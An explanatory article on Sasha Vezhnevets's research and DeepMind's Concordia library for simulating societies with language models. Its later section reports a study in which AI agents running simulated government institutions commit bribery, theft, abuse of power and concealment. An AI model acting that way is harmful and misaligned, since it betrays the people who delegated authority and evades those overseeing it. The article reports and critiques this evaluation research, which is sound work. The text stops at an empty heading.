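# Sasha Vezhnevets and the Concordia library for simulating societies with language models

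## Who is Sasha Vezhnevets, and how did he come to simulate societies?

Alexander "Sasha" Vezhnevets is a research scientist in London at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. He co-created Concordia, an open-source software library released in 2023 for simulating societies with language models. A researcher describes some people and a setting, such as a small town before an election, and language models then write what each person does and what happens as a result. Vezhnevets's best-known earlier work is FeUdal Networks, a 2017 design for agents that learn to play video games.

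Metrics and Models' announcement of a talk he gave in September 2025, *Concordia, a multi-actor generative agent based modelling system* (2025), lists him as a staff research scientist. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a June position paper he co-wrote, still lists him at DeepMind. He also still works with Concordia. He wrote *Persona Generators* (2026), on producing varied simulated people, with Davide Paglieri and others, and the team ran its comparisons in the library.

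Concordia matters because it might let researchers test ideas that are hard or impossible to test on real people. Nobody can rerun a town's election under a different voting rule, and testing an unfinished app on real users is slow and expensive. Researchers could run such trials on a computer first if simulated people behaved enough like real ones. That is far from certain, as the library's creators acknowledged at the start. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* that finding out when a simulation's predictions carry over to real life should be the young field's highest priority.

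An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals following rules, which researchers run to see what the interactions produce. A modeller of a fishery might give every simulated fisher the rule "set more nets if yesterday's catch was good" and watch whether the stock collapses. The method is decades old, but someone has to write the rules, so the simulated individuals tend to be crude. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its training text covers so much of human life that a user can prompt it to answer questions or play a role, such as a fisher with debts and a grudge against the harbourmaster, and get plausible behaviour without anyone writing rules for it. A generative agent-based model uses a language model to generate the individuals' behaviour, and often their surroundings too. Concordia is a library for building such models.

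Vezhnevets came to simulating societies from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward that measures how well it did, without being shown what to do. The training procedure then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely.

Vezhnevets's own publication list, *AI/ML Publications*, goes back to a 2005 paper on making a standard classification method work better on cases outside its training data. The computer-science bibliography dblp, on its page *Alexander Vezhnevets*, lists a 2012 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich on dividing photographs into labelled regions when the training pictures carry only coarse labels, followed by several years of papers on finding objects in images. From 2016 on, he writes about agents that learn to act, and above all about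 how they might plan further ahead than the next move.

### FeUdal Networks

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of lethal traps, clearly illustrates the problem that FeUdal Networks addressed. The player must make a long run of correct moves before scoring anything, so an agent that tries moves at random almost never reaches the first reward. When it does, the training procedure has little information about which of the many earlier moves helped. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels, so that a higher level can make a few large decisions while a lower level handles the many small ones. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a "feudal" version in 1993, in which each level sets goals for the level below without specifying how to reach them. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues rebuilt the idea with modern neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical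 Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

Their network has two modules, the Manager and the Worker, which share only the layers that process the screen. The Manager converts the screen into a state $s$, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point on a map learned during training. It then outputs a goal $g$, the direction in which the state should move on that map over the next $c$ steps (ten in the experiments). The Worker receives the screen and the recent goals and chooses the joystick move. The goals enter its calculation through a multiplication with no constant term, so training cannot produce a Worker that ignores them.

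To make the Worker follow the arrows, the designers pay it an extra reward whenever the state has moved the right way:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

The cosine of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each of the last $c$ steps, the formula takes the cosine between the goal set at that step and the movement since then, and it averages the results.

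Suppose that the map is two-dimensional, $c = 2$, and the Manager's goal at both earlier steps was (1, 0), or "go right". The state started at (0, 0), moved up to (0, 4), and then moved right to (3, 4). Over the last step it moved by (3, 0), in the same direction as the goal, so the cosine is 1. Over the last two steps it moved by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The Worker's reward is the average, 0.8. Without the detour upwards, it would have been 1. Distance doesn't affect the reward, so a movement of (30, 40) would also have scored 0.6. The team chose directions over fixed destinations because a Worker can more reliably move the state in a given direction than to an arbitrary point, and because the same direction can be useful in many places. In the submarine game Seaquest, one goal turned out to mean roughly "swim up for air".

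The Manager learns separately, from the game's own score. After $c$ steps, the training procedure checks where the state went. If the score was better than the Manager had predicted, the update turns the arrow towards the direction taken, and if it was worse, away from it. No learning signal passes from the Worker back to the Manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues reasoned that such a signal would make the goals lose their meaning as directions and become just more numbers inside the network, and a version they trained that way did clearly worse. Dayan and Hinton's 1993 proposal hid the game's reward from the lower level entirely, but the 2017 Worker receives a weighted sum of that reward and the reward for following the Manager's goals, which worked better than hiding the game's reward.

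FeUdal Networks was compared on Montezuma's Revenge with a single-level agent of about the same size, built on a standard network with memory (an LSTM). FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM agent needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for that first room, and stayed there until about 900 million. Two of the subgoals the Manager found, at a ladder and a key, nearly matched ones that other researchers had earlier put in by hand.

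Results on other Atari games were more mixed. The new design scored seven times as high as the plain agent on Frostbite and matched it on Hero and Space Invaders, but the plain agent did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. This fits the explanation that the hierarchy helps when rewards come late and hinders when quick reactions are enough, though it leaves the Alien result unexplained. The Atari learning curves show the average of each method's five best agents out of a hundred runs with randomly drawn settings, so they are a poor guide to a typical run.

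According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), later systems such as HIRO and Director kept the Manager and Worker and improved how they learn, but a Manager that rarely receives any reward can still set goals that teach the Worker nothing.

### Other players

Vezhnevets's next papers placed agents among other learners, whereas in a game like Montezuma's Revenge nothing on the screen tries to predict what the agent will do next. He was one of many co-authors on the 2019 *Nature* paper about playing StarCraft II at grandmaster level. That same year he began publishing with Joel Leibo, a DeepMind colleague who later co-wrote the Concordia paper.

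Their first joint project applied the feudal idea to games against opponents. In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019) built a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players wander over a grid, see only a small patch around them, pick up rocks, papers or scissors, and then confront each other. A good player scouts first to see what the other has been collecting. In the 2017 design, the high-level choice was a direction on the map, and one could check whether the state had moved that way. In the new design, the high-level choice is a guess about the opponent's hidden strategy, and the low level carries out a response to it. The learning procedure can use what the opponent saw during training, but the agent has to guess the strategy without that information during play.

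The test pitted the agents against opponents they had never met. The ordinary agents, which had trained only against their own kind, did barely better than chance. The new agent won most of its confrontations, but by thin margins, because practice against strong opponents had made it cautious.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this sort of test into a public benchmark. Researchers could train a group of agents however they liked in any of 21 small game worlds. Melting Pot then placed members of the group among unfamiliar partners, in about 85 test situations. Many of the worlds are social dilemmas. In one, everyone earns reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless somebody cleans the river.

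Agents that scored well in training often did not score well with strangers. Some agents trained to maximise the group's total reward had learned only to cooperate, and strangers who did not cooperate took advantage of them. In the river game, though, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random. Vezhnevets's design from the rock-paper-scissors work ranked second on average, behind a general-purpose algorithm.

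*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 worlds and 250 test situations, and the project had become more ambitious. The team compared it to agent-based modelling in economics, with learning agents in place of scripted ones, and hoped that groups of agents would form an artificial civil society with its own norms and institutions. They contrasted this with "solipsistic" AI research, a word that Vezhnevets and his co-authors later used in the title of their 2026 paper.

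The tools of 2022 probably could not have achieved this, partly because every behaviour had to come from a reward. To create the unfamiliar partners for Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues had to work out which game events to reward to produce each character. Where no single reward would do, as with a player who cleans the river only if others are cleaning, they trained several simple behaviours and chained them together with hand-written code. These partners ran on a network adapted from FeUdal Networks, with the goals supplied from outside, so the designers were in effect doing the Manager's job themselves. This method is workable for a rule as simple as "cleans if others clean", but not for a character like "a shopkeeper who gives credit to regulars but is wary of the mayor's cousin".

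The other obstacle was that the agents had no language or culture. Leibo and his co-authors named communication as the largest area of research missing from the 2021 suite, although they saw no reason why others could not add it. The agents began with no knowledge of how people live. They saw coloured pixels, received numbers, and trained for a billion steps in a single small world, so each time they had to develop even simple conventions, such as taking turns, from scratch.

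### A library of options

A language model has both of the missing things, because it learned from human language and a great deal of human custom. The 2023 Concordia paper proposes language models as the next "model animal" for studying social dilemmas, after *Homo economicus* and the reinforcement learning agent, which the team jokingly calls "Homo-RLicus".

It also links the new agents to the old ones. In reinforcement learning, an option is a piece of behaviour, such as "go to the door", which an agent can start, follow until it ends, and then swap for another. Much of the work on hierarchy was about how an agent could discover useful options for itself. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that one can view a language model as a "library of pre-trained options". The model has already learned the behaviours from text, and the remaining task is to call up the right one. In Concordia, an English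 description of the agent and its situation does this. The Manager's arrow had that role in FeUdal Networks, but it was a string of numbers that took millions of steps to learn. A researcher can write the description in a minute, and other agents can change it by telling the agent something new. Vezhnevets and colleagues also suggest that a Concordia agent could supervise a reward-driven component in the feudal manner, and cite the 2017 work.

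The authors offer this as one interpretation, and it is less exact than it sounds. In 2017 they could hold a goal fixed, watch what the Worker did with it, and rely on training that had rewarded the Worker for following it. They have no such guarantee with a paragraph about a wary shopkeeper, which may lead a language model to reproduce how wary shopkeepers behave or only how people write about them.

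## How does a Concordia simulation work?

A Concordia simulation consists of agents and a Game Master. The agents are usually simulated people, and each one states in plain English what it is trying to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The Game Master decides whether the attempt succeeds, keeps the records, and tells the agents what they see and hear. Vezhnevets and colleagues borrowed the role from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what their characters try to do and one person narrates the results.

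Concordia also borrows from those games a way to keep an improvised story consistent. Players invent most of the story as they go, but they record a few things, such as each character's health points, and a character whose points run out is dead no matter what the player says. Concordia does the same with grounded variables, which are quantities, such as money, that the simulation tracks explicitly. The researcher chooses these variables for each experiment, such as the vote count in an election or the stock of lobsters in a fishery. Everything else about the simulated world exists only as text.

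### How an agent remembers

An agent soon lives through more than a researcher can usefully put in one prompt. Concordia therefore stores each agent's experiences as English sentences in a long-term memory and looks up a few of them when they matter. The method comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who filled a small simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters run by a language model. Their program gives every memory a score:

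$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a percent for every simulated hour since the character last retrieved the memory, so it is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine between two vectors, one representing the memory and the other the current question. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and weights them by the α's. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt.

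Concordia started with this design but has partly moved away from it. In October 2024 its developers stopped one widely used retrieval component from weighting memories by recency or importance, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025). In March 2026 they removed the lookup of relevant memories from the library's basic agent, writing in Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) that it "does not really help here" and can be confusing.

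To give a new agent a past, a language model writes a backstory from a few facts, such as age, gender and personality traits, and then a series of formative memories from different ages. These become the first entries in the agent's long-term memory.

### The four equations

Each component of an agent summarizes one aspect of the agent or its circumstances in a short statement, such as "Alice is at work". Most components do this by retrieving memories and querying the language model, but a component can also contain ordinary code. For instance, a hunger component can count the calories an agent has eaten and the hours since its last meal. Together, the statements form the agent's working memory, which is the language model's input when it generates the agent's action.

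Vezhnevets and colleagues write the whole process as four sampling steps:

$$\text{Action:}\quad a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

$$\text{Component update:}\quad z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$$

$$\text{Event:}\quad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

$$\text{Observation:}\quad \mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$$

Here $p$ is the language model, and $x \sim p(\cdot \mid y)$ means giving the model the text $y$ and taking $x$ from what it writes. The model's output is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. The subscript $t$ counts time steps. The working memory $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the set of component statements $z^i_t$, and $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the long-term memory. Each $f$ is a function that arranges the material into a prompt, and the simplest version of $f^a$ joins the statements together.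 The results are the attempted action $a_t$, the event statement $e_t$, which records in English what actually happened, and the observations $\mathbf{o}_{t+1}$ sent to the agents.

Two symbols change meaning between equations. In the action equation, $\mathbf{z}$ is the agent's working memory, but in the last two equations it is the Game Master's, because the Game Master has its own components and long-term memory. The component update applies to both the agent and the Game Master. The index $i$ numbers the components in the second equation and the players in the fourth.

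The first two equations are nearly the same, since in both the language model reads some text and writes a little more. The only real difference is that the Game Master treats the text from the action step as something attempted in the world. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore note that one can think of components as sub-agents, and of an agent as a special kind of component.

### A round of drinks

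One of the library's examples puts four friends in a snowed-in pub, where two of them are arguing about a crashed car. An invented turn in that pub shows how the equations work. Alice has 5 pounds and doesn't know that a round for the four friends costs 12.

The Game Master starts the turn by updating its components. It then tells Alice the part of the world's state that she is entitled to know, which is that she is at the bar with 5 pounds in her purse, but not how much money Bob has. Her long-term memory stores this information, and her components update. Each pub agent has three components, one each for questions about the situation, the person and what such a person would do. The library's creators took these questions from March and Olsen. Alice's first component now reads "Alice is snowed in with her friends, and Bob is still furious about his car". The second reads "Alice can't bear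 a quarrel". The third builds on both and reads "Someone like Alice would try to cheer everybody up". The formatting function joins the three texts and adds the question of what Alice does next. The language model then writes her action, $a_t$, as "Alice orders a round for all four friends".

The Game Master has to turn this attempt into an event. Its location component contributes "All four friends are in the bar", and a price component contributes "A round costs 12 pounds". Its money component stores Alice's balance, 5 pounds, as a number in ordinary Python code. The 2023 design lets the Game Master's components see the attempt before the event statement exists, and a careful designer would check the balance at that point. The language model has to work out from the English sentence that Alice is trying to spend 12 pounds. Code then compares 12 with 5, so the result doesn't depend on how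 persuasively Alice asked. The money component adds "Alice cannot afford this" to the prompt, and the language model writes $e_t$: "Alice orders a round, but she can't cover it, and the landlord pours nothing".

Her balance stays at 5. The Game Master adds the event to its memory, updates its components, and writes an observation for each friend who could have noticed. Bob, on the next stool, receives "Alice tried to buy everyone a drink but didn't have enough money". He doesn't learn how much is in her purse, and if he had been outside digging out the car, he would have received nothing. This sentence is in his memory when his turn comes, so he might offer the missing 7 pounds, and the same comparison would then allow the purchase.

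The check has to come before the event statement. If the code ran only afterwards, the language model could write that the landlord pours four pints, and Bob would remember a drink that nobody had paid for while the balance stayed at 5 pounds. Putting the balance in the prompt isn't enough, because language models sometimes ignore facts in the prompt. In one case from *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that simulate environments, the prompt gives a task's status as "in progress" and a command then marks the task as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that nothing would change. Two other models made up error messages, one about an unmet dependency and one about a missing task. The benchmark didn't test Concordia, but a Game Master's language model has much the same job.

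Concordia's own inventory component also relies on the language model more than the term "grounded variable" suggests. The release notes mention a prompt for calculating inventories, and a September 2024 version added an optional setting that prevents inventory quantities from increasing, which could stop the model from inventing money.

The text in every step makes mistakes easier to trace. Concordia can store the component statements alongside each action, so a researcher who finds Alice behaving strangely can check whether her action was reasonable given what the language model had read. If it was, the fault lies in the components; otherwise it lies in the model, and the stored text won't explain why the model failed.

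### Phones and nested games

The title of the 2023 paper refers to actions grounded in "physical, social, or digital space". The pub has a physical side, since the Game Master checks whether an action is physically plausible, and a social one, since much depends on who has fallen out with whom. Digital space needs extra machinery because software accepts only definite inputs. A person can respond to "let's sort something out next week", but a calendar app requires a list of people to invite.

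The team addressed this with a simulated smartphone. A component of the main Game Master checks every event for signs of phone use. When Alice decides to arrange a meeting with Bob, this component starts a second Game Master that handles only Alice and her phone. The language model picks an app and one of its functions from a menu, then fills in the details the function requires. "Alice sets up a meeting with Bob" might become `add_meeting(participant="Bob")`, which ordinary code carries out. The program adds a notification if one is needed, and the phone's Game Master takes over again in case the task requires more steps. Concordia builds the menu from the short descriptions that programmers put next to each function in the app's code.

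The researcher decides how realistic the apps are. In the simplest case, using an app only adds a line to the log ("Bob plans his trip on the TripAdvisor app"), so a calendar invitation would never reach anyone. A small program can instead keep an actual calendar that agents add to and read from. The language model can also stand in for an app, for instance by acting as a search engine, or the researcher can connect a real service for the simulated people to use.

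The phone is one example of a nested game, in which one Game Master temporarily hands control to another. Vezhnevets and colleagues also describe a fishing village whose main clock advances an hour at a time. When a villager goes fishing, a component starts a Game Master with shorter time steps, which simulates the trip in detail and then returns its memories to the main one. Conversations in the 2023 examples work the same way. Nesting lets a researcher study the fishing closely without simulating the rest of village life in the same detail.

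### The 2025 redesign

In the 2023 code, agents and the Game Master had similar internal structures but were different kinds of object. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) describe a rebuilt library, released as version 2.0 in July 2025. They modelled it on game engines such as Unity, which studios use to build many different video games from shared parts. Everything that acts is now an entity, which is little more than a name and a set of components. The Game Master is an entity too, so a researcher can swap its components as easily as Alice's. An entity can also represent a company or a court, with components such as accounting ledgers or court proceedings. Vezhnevets and colleagues call the simulated individuals "actors" because they expected "agent" to become the name of a category of tech product.

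The library makes two main calls on an entity. "Observe" delivers information, and "act" requests an action. On an "act" call, any number of context components supply text, and exactly one acting component combines it and returns a single action. The other components can then react to the outcome. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify the limit of one acting component by assuming that an actor does one thing per step. A step can last a second or a year, which makes this assumption less restrictive. The limit also makes experiments cleaner, because a researcher can replace an entity's acting component without changing what the entity knows.

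Kinds of agent differ largely in their decision logic, the fixed sequence of questions that an agent's language model answers before the agent acts. Each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) turned three rival psychological theories into three such sequences and ran them through simulated laboratory experiments. The setting also mattered. The team first placed all the participants in the same location, such as a café, just before their laboratory appointment. This clashed with some characters' personalities and set off psychological conflicts unrelated to the experiment, so the team let each participant start somewhere that suited them.

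The redesign also puts a separate "engine" in charge of the order of turns. The sequential engine takes actors one at a time, as in a conversation. The simultaneous engine has everyone act within the same step, which suits a sealed-bid auction. The asynchronous engine lets actors act at any time, as people do on social media. The 2025 paper already describes asynchronous operation, but the release notes list the engine as new in version 2.4.0, released on 6 March 2026. The library's package page, Google DeepMind's *Concordia*, also shows version 2.4.0. Users supply their own language model, and the page describes Concordia as "not an officially supported Google product".

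Vezhnevets and colleagues hope to split the work between engineers, who write components in Python, and designers, who assemble them into scenarios. Designers can start from "prefabs", which are ready-made bundles of components. A designer should be able to adjust two components to see how an actor would behave with a worse memory but a stronger sense of social obligation. The same components are meant to serve people who test AI systems, write stories or model real societies.

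Although the 2025 design makes simulations easier to change, writing one still takes a fair amount of programming. According to United Nations University, which has built a web form for setting up Concordia simulations without code, the library's standard examples take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, even with only two to four agents and ready-made parts. Research scenarios with large sets of characters exceed 7,000 lines.

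### The costs

A Concordia simulation makes many calls to the language model. In the pub, one turn takes at least three calls for Alice's components, one for her action, one for the event, and up to four for what the friends observe. That makes nine, or 36 for a round in which all four friends act. If a round covers ten minutes, a three-hour evening takes 648 calls, before counting any that the Game Master needs for its own components. According to the 2023 paper, waiting for these calls is the library's performance bottleneck. Faster models have not solved the problem. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) advertises a way to resume interrupted simulations, using the example of a two-hour run that fails at step 18 of 20.

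The obvious remedy is to run the agents' turns in parallel, but then they can contradict each other. If Alice and Bob both reach for the last packet of crisps and the Game Master handles their attempts separately, both may succeed because the packet was still there when each attempt began. The 2023 library had an option for concurrent turns, but its creators warned that this "often leads to inconsistencies" and told users to try it at their own risk. They removed the option in September 2024. Version 2.4.0 fixes further concurrency bugs in the simultaneous engine. In its asynchronous engine, the Game Master has to prevent clashes.

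Some errors have come from the library itself rather than the language model. Until a fix in February 2026, the library's memory could discard an agent's action as a duplicate if the agent had done the same thing in an earlier round, leaving the Game Master with out-of-date information. If Alice had ordered more drinks in exactly the same words as before, the simulation might have gone back to her first order. A bug like this is easy to miss because the language model will write a plausible story around the wrong facts.

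The language model fills in any facts that nobody has grounded. For example, when an agent first tries to leave a pub by the back door, the model generates an answer about whether the door exists, and the Game Master's memory stores that answer as a sentence. If a later prompt omits the sentence, or the model fails to use it, the simulation may continue as if there were no door. Users have added their own fixes for such problems. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), which used Concordia to study how language models reason about other people's minds, includes a component that works out, after each update, which agents an action affects and how. The United Nations University builder can recover a variable's history by having a language model read the finished log. This may help with analysis, but it can't prevent agents from overspending during the simulation.

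Researchers can always ground more of the simulated world, but each new variable needs code to track it and rules for what may change it. The language model was supposed to save researchers from writing such rules. In practice, they have to guess which facts their results will depend on, ground those, and leave the rest to the model.

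## What is his case for simulating societies with language models?

In most computer models of society, the simulated people work out which action will benefit them most and then take it. Vezhnevets and his co-authors think this is unrealistic, because real people mostly do what others expect of someone like them. Language models have learned many such expectations from text, so they might make better simulated people.

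### The trouble with payoffs

A modeller using reinforcement learning has to supply a reward, and one using game theory has to specify in advance what each person gains from every combination of choices. Vezhnevets and colleagues accept that game theory has had many successes, but they object that it requires the modeller to know already how people's choices combine to produce incentives, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

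Suppose two fishers share a lobster ground, and each can hold back or overfish. If both hold back, each earns 3. If only one overfishes, that one earns 4 and the other gets nothing, and if both overfish, each earns 1. Each fisher earns more by overfishing whatever the other does, so the model predicts a ruined fishery. But the neighbours disapprove of overfishing, and the modeller wants to include that by subtracting a number for shame from the overfisher's payoff. If the number is 0.5, overfishing is still the better choice. If it is 1.5, holding back is better, and the fishery survives. The prediction therefore depends on the number chosen for shame, which nobody knows how to measure.

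In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) add that such numbers come from outside the model. The modeller fixes what people want before the simulation starts, so the simulation can't show how they came to want it or why they might change their minds.

### Two ways of deciding

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished two ways of making a decision. Leibo and his co-authors write each of them as a sequence of questions:

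| Logic of consequence | Logic of appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each one? | What kind of person am I? |
| Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person like me do in a situation like this? |

A fisher who follows the first logic estimates the price of an egg-bearing lobster, the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. A fisher who follows the second thinks "I'm a member of the co-operative, and members throw these back", and may never compare outcomes. Both may throw the lobster back, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which logic someone is using.

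Leibo and colleagues cite a study that asked expert bow makers among the Hadza, a people who get most of their meat by hunting with bows, why they make bows the way they do. The makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most explained their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that people can do something very well by following custom. It is weaker evidence against the economists, who can reply that copying your elders is a sensible choice when a failed experiment might leave you without food.

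### A theory of norms

The 2023 Concordia paper used March and Olsen's questions mainly to build agents. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, turned them into a general theory of how people judge what is appropriate and what that implies for AI. The 2026 paper is a separate, shorter statement of the theory for economists and cognitive scientists. It models a person, say Alice, as an actor playing Alice. The actor's language model predicts what Alice would do next, and the prediction becomes her action. The authors call this predictive pattern completion.

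They define norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent, such as driving on the left. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. A behaviour is normative if there is a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative, and that convention is shared widely enough to hold among strangers.

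The definition of a convention can be tested by editing an actor's memories. A researcher takes an actor who remembers action $a$ in some situation and rewrites a fraction $f$ of those memories to show a different action, $a'$. The actor is sensitive to convention if $a'$ becomes steadily more likely as $f$ rises. For example, a researcher could give a simulated fisher ten memories of neighbours throwing small lobsters back, change three, then seven, then all ten to show the neighbours keeping them, and count how often the fisher keeps a small lobster. This is impossible with a real fisher but easy in Concordia, where the researcher only has to edit sentences.

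Sanctions also work differently from rewards in this theory. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, you don't punish the prime minister, who never hears it, but you do teach your friend what people expect of prime ministers. A language model can learn from the remark by reading it, but a reinforcement learner that responds only to its own rewards would learn nothing from it.

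The theory depends on language models having absorbed such expectations. Vezhnevets and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and their list of unsolved problems includes the risk that a model has mostly absorbed stereotypes. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could study how rules arise as well as how people follow them. One proposal is to simulate the California gold rush and medieval Iceland, where, according to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, legal order arose without central enforcement. Researchers could vary the number of people and see when order breaks down.

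I expect a sceptical historian to attack this step, since the language model has probably read about the gold rush and may reproduce the known ending. The theory also starts with adults who already have a culture. It might explain how miners from existing societies agree on a new rule about claims, but Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that it explains less about where culture originally came from.

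### Is calculation just another norm?

People do sometimes calculate, and Leibo and colleagues explain this by treating the logic of consequence as a procedure that some communities teach and enforce. Journals reject economists' papers that break the axioms of the field, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. In those settings, calculating is the appropriate thing to do. They don't deny that incentives affect behaviour, but they claim that pattern completion can explain the same effects without assuming a built-in drive to maximise anything, and that their theory is therefore simpler.

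The claim to simplicity is not very convincing. The theory's one mechanism is a language model with a vast number of learned parameters, and a researcher can also choose the memories and questions that go into it. A theory this flexible can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The theory would be more impressive if it predicted something that economists' models get wrong, and the memory-editing test is a step towards that.

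Another problem is that once a language model can predict text, developers usually train it further with rewards for giving answers that people prefer or for solving problems correctly. The resulting models can pursue goals over long tasks. The language model may therefore be a reward-maximiser itself, which is what the authors wanted to get rid of.

Their answer to the economists suggests the reply that goal-seeking is another pattern for the model to complete. If a prompt contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits and a question about the most effective action, a model trained on many business texts will continue with something profitable. The model need not contain anything that adds up profits, because the goal is part of the text it continues.

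That may be a fair description of a model trained only on text, but the question remains open for a model that was also rewarded for results. Another part of the theory adds to the difficulty. The authors distinguish explicit norms, which a person can recall and state, from implicit ones, which repetition has built into the network. They expect the implicit norm to win when the two conflict, and they note that changing a language model's weights shapes its behaviour more robustly than prompting does. By the same reasoning, a model that reward training has made helpful and polite may stay that way when a prompt tells it to be a spiteful harbourmaster. Researchers who want realistic villagers therefore have to consider how the model was rewarded as well as the text it was trained on.

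### Three kinds of user

In the 2025 paper on the redesigned library, Vezhnevets and colleagues sort Concordia's users by what they want from it. They adapted the scheme from the game designer Ron Edwards, who divided tabletop role-players by whether they want a fair contest, a good story or a consistent imaginary world.

Evaluationists want to compare AI systems, so they need identical starting conditions and clear scores, as in the Concordia Contest, a competition for agents that have to deal with strangers. They can also look for the cause of a failure. For example, if an agent keeps losing negotiations, they can swap its planning component and run the test again.

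Dramatists want a good story, so they might have the Game Master tell the villain, but not the hero, what happens in the third act.

Simulationists want to understand the real world, for example by finding which rules keep people from exhausting a shared fishery. Some care mainly about correct forecasts, but the authors think most want a laboratory for exploring what would have happened under different rules.

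Any of the three might also want to generate training data for other AI systems, and the purpose determines what good data looks like. Stories could train a model to write better, and realistic simulations could teach a model about social cause and effect.

The authors warn that no single scenario can serve all three purposes equally well. A Game Master that lets the hero survive a fall for the sake of the plot is useless for studying the effects of falls. Simulationists are particularly at risk of this kind of distortion because language models are trained on a lot of fiction, in which feuds escalate and secrets come out. A simulated village may therefore be more eventful than a real one, even if nobody asked for drama.

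### Corruption in simulated governments

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), who did not help build Concordia, used it for an Evaluationist purpose in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*. They wanted to know whether AI agents would follow the rules if governments gave them authority. Each agent played an institution, such as the Treasury or Parliament.

They set up three types of government. The "communist" one had 21 institutions and a concentrated executive. The "socialist" one had 23, including an elected parliament and a constitutional court. The "federal" one had 28, with separate branches modelled on those of the United States. The Game Master's instructions did not introduce any corruption. A separate language model then read the transcripts in 28,112 segments and scored each for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. A run counted as a governance failure if even one segment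 passed the threshold. It counted as severe corruption if a segment showed a serious case of bribery, theft or similar misconduct.

The table gives the percentage of runs with any governance failure, followed by the percentage with severe corruption.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 / 50 | 30 / 10 | 75 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 80 / 40 |
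| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 / 60 | 70 / 30 | 90 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 / 70 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 / 80 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails everywhere. I don't think their numbers support this. Claude's failure rate differs by 70 points between the socialist and federal governments, but under the socialist government, Claude and the 2B Qwen model differ by 90 points. They also suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm the effect of structure, yet GPT-5 mini and Claude, surely the most capable of the six, failed least often.

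The samples are also small, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination. GPT-5 mini's 30% under the socialist government has a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%, which overlaps the interval for its 88% under the communist one.

The scoring is also a problem. Human readers checked 200 segments and agreed with 82% of the judge's accusations, while the judge caught 74% of the cases the humans found. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low. That would be reasonable for individual segments, but each run had roughly 156 of them, and one false accusation is enough to fail the run.

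They got a similar pattern from GPT-5 mini after removing the political labels, so the word "communist" alone doesn't explain the result. They also report, without giving figures, that light safeguards, such as a charter banning bribes, helped in some settings. All the results come from Concordia, and the researchers acknowledge that its Game Master may have influenced them.

The study avoids one difficulty of simulating people, because its agents stand for AI agents and nobody has to show that they resemble human officials. Vedanta and Kumaraguru warn against reading the results as a comparison of real governments.

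### Can an auditor trust the record?

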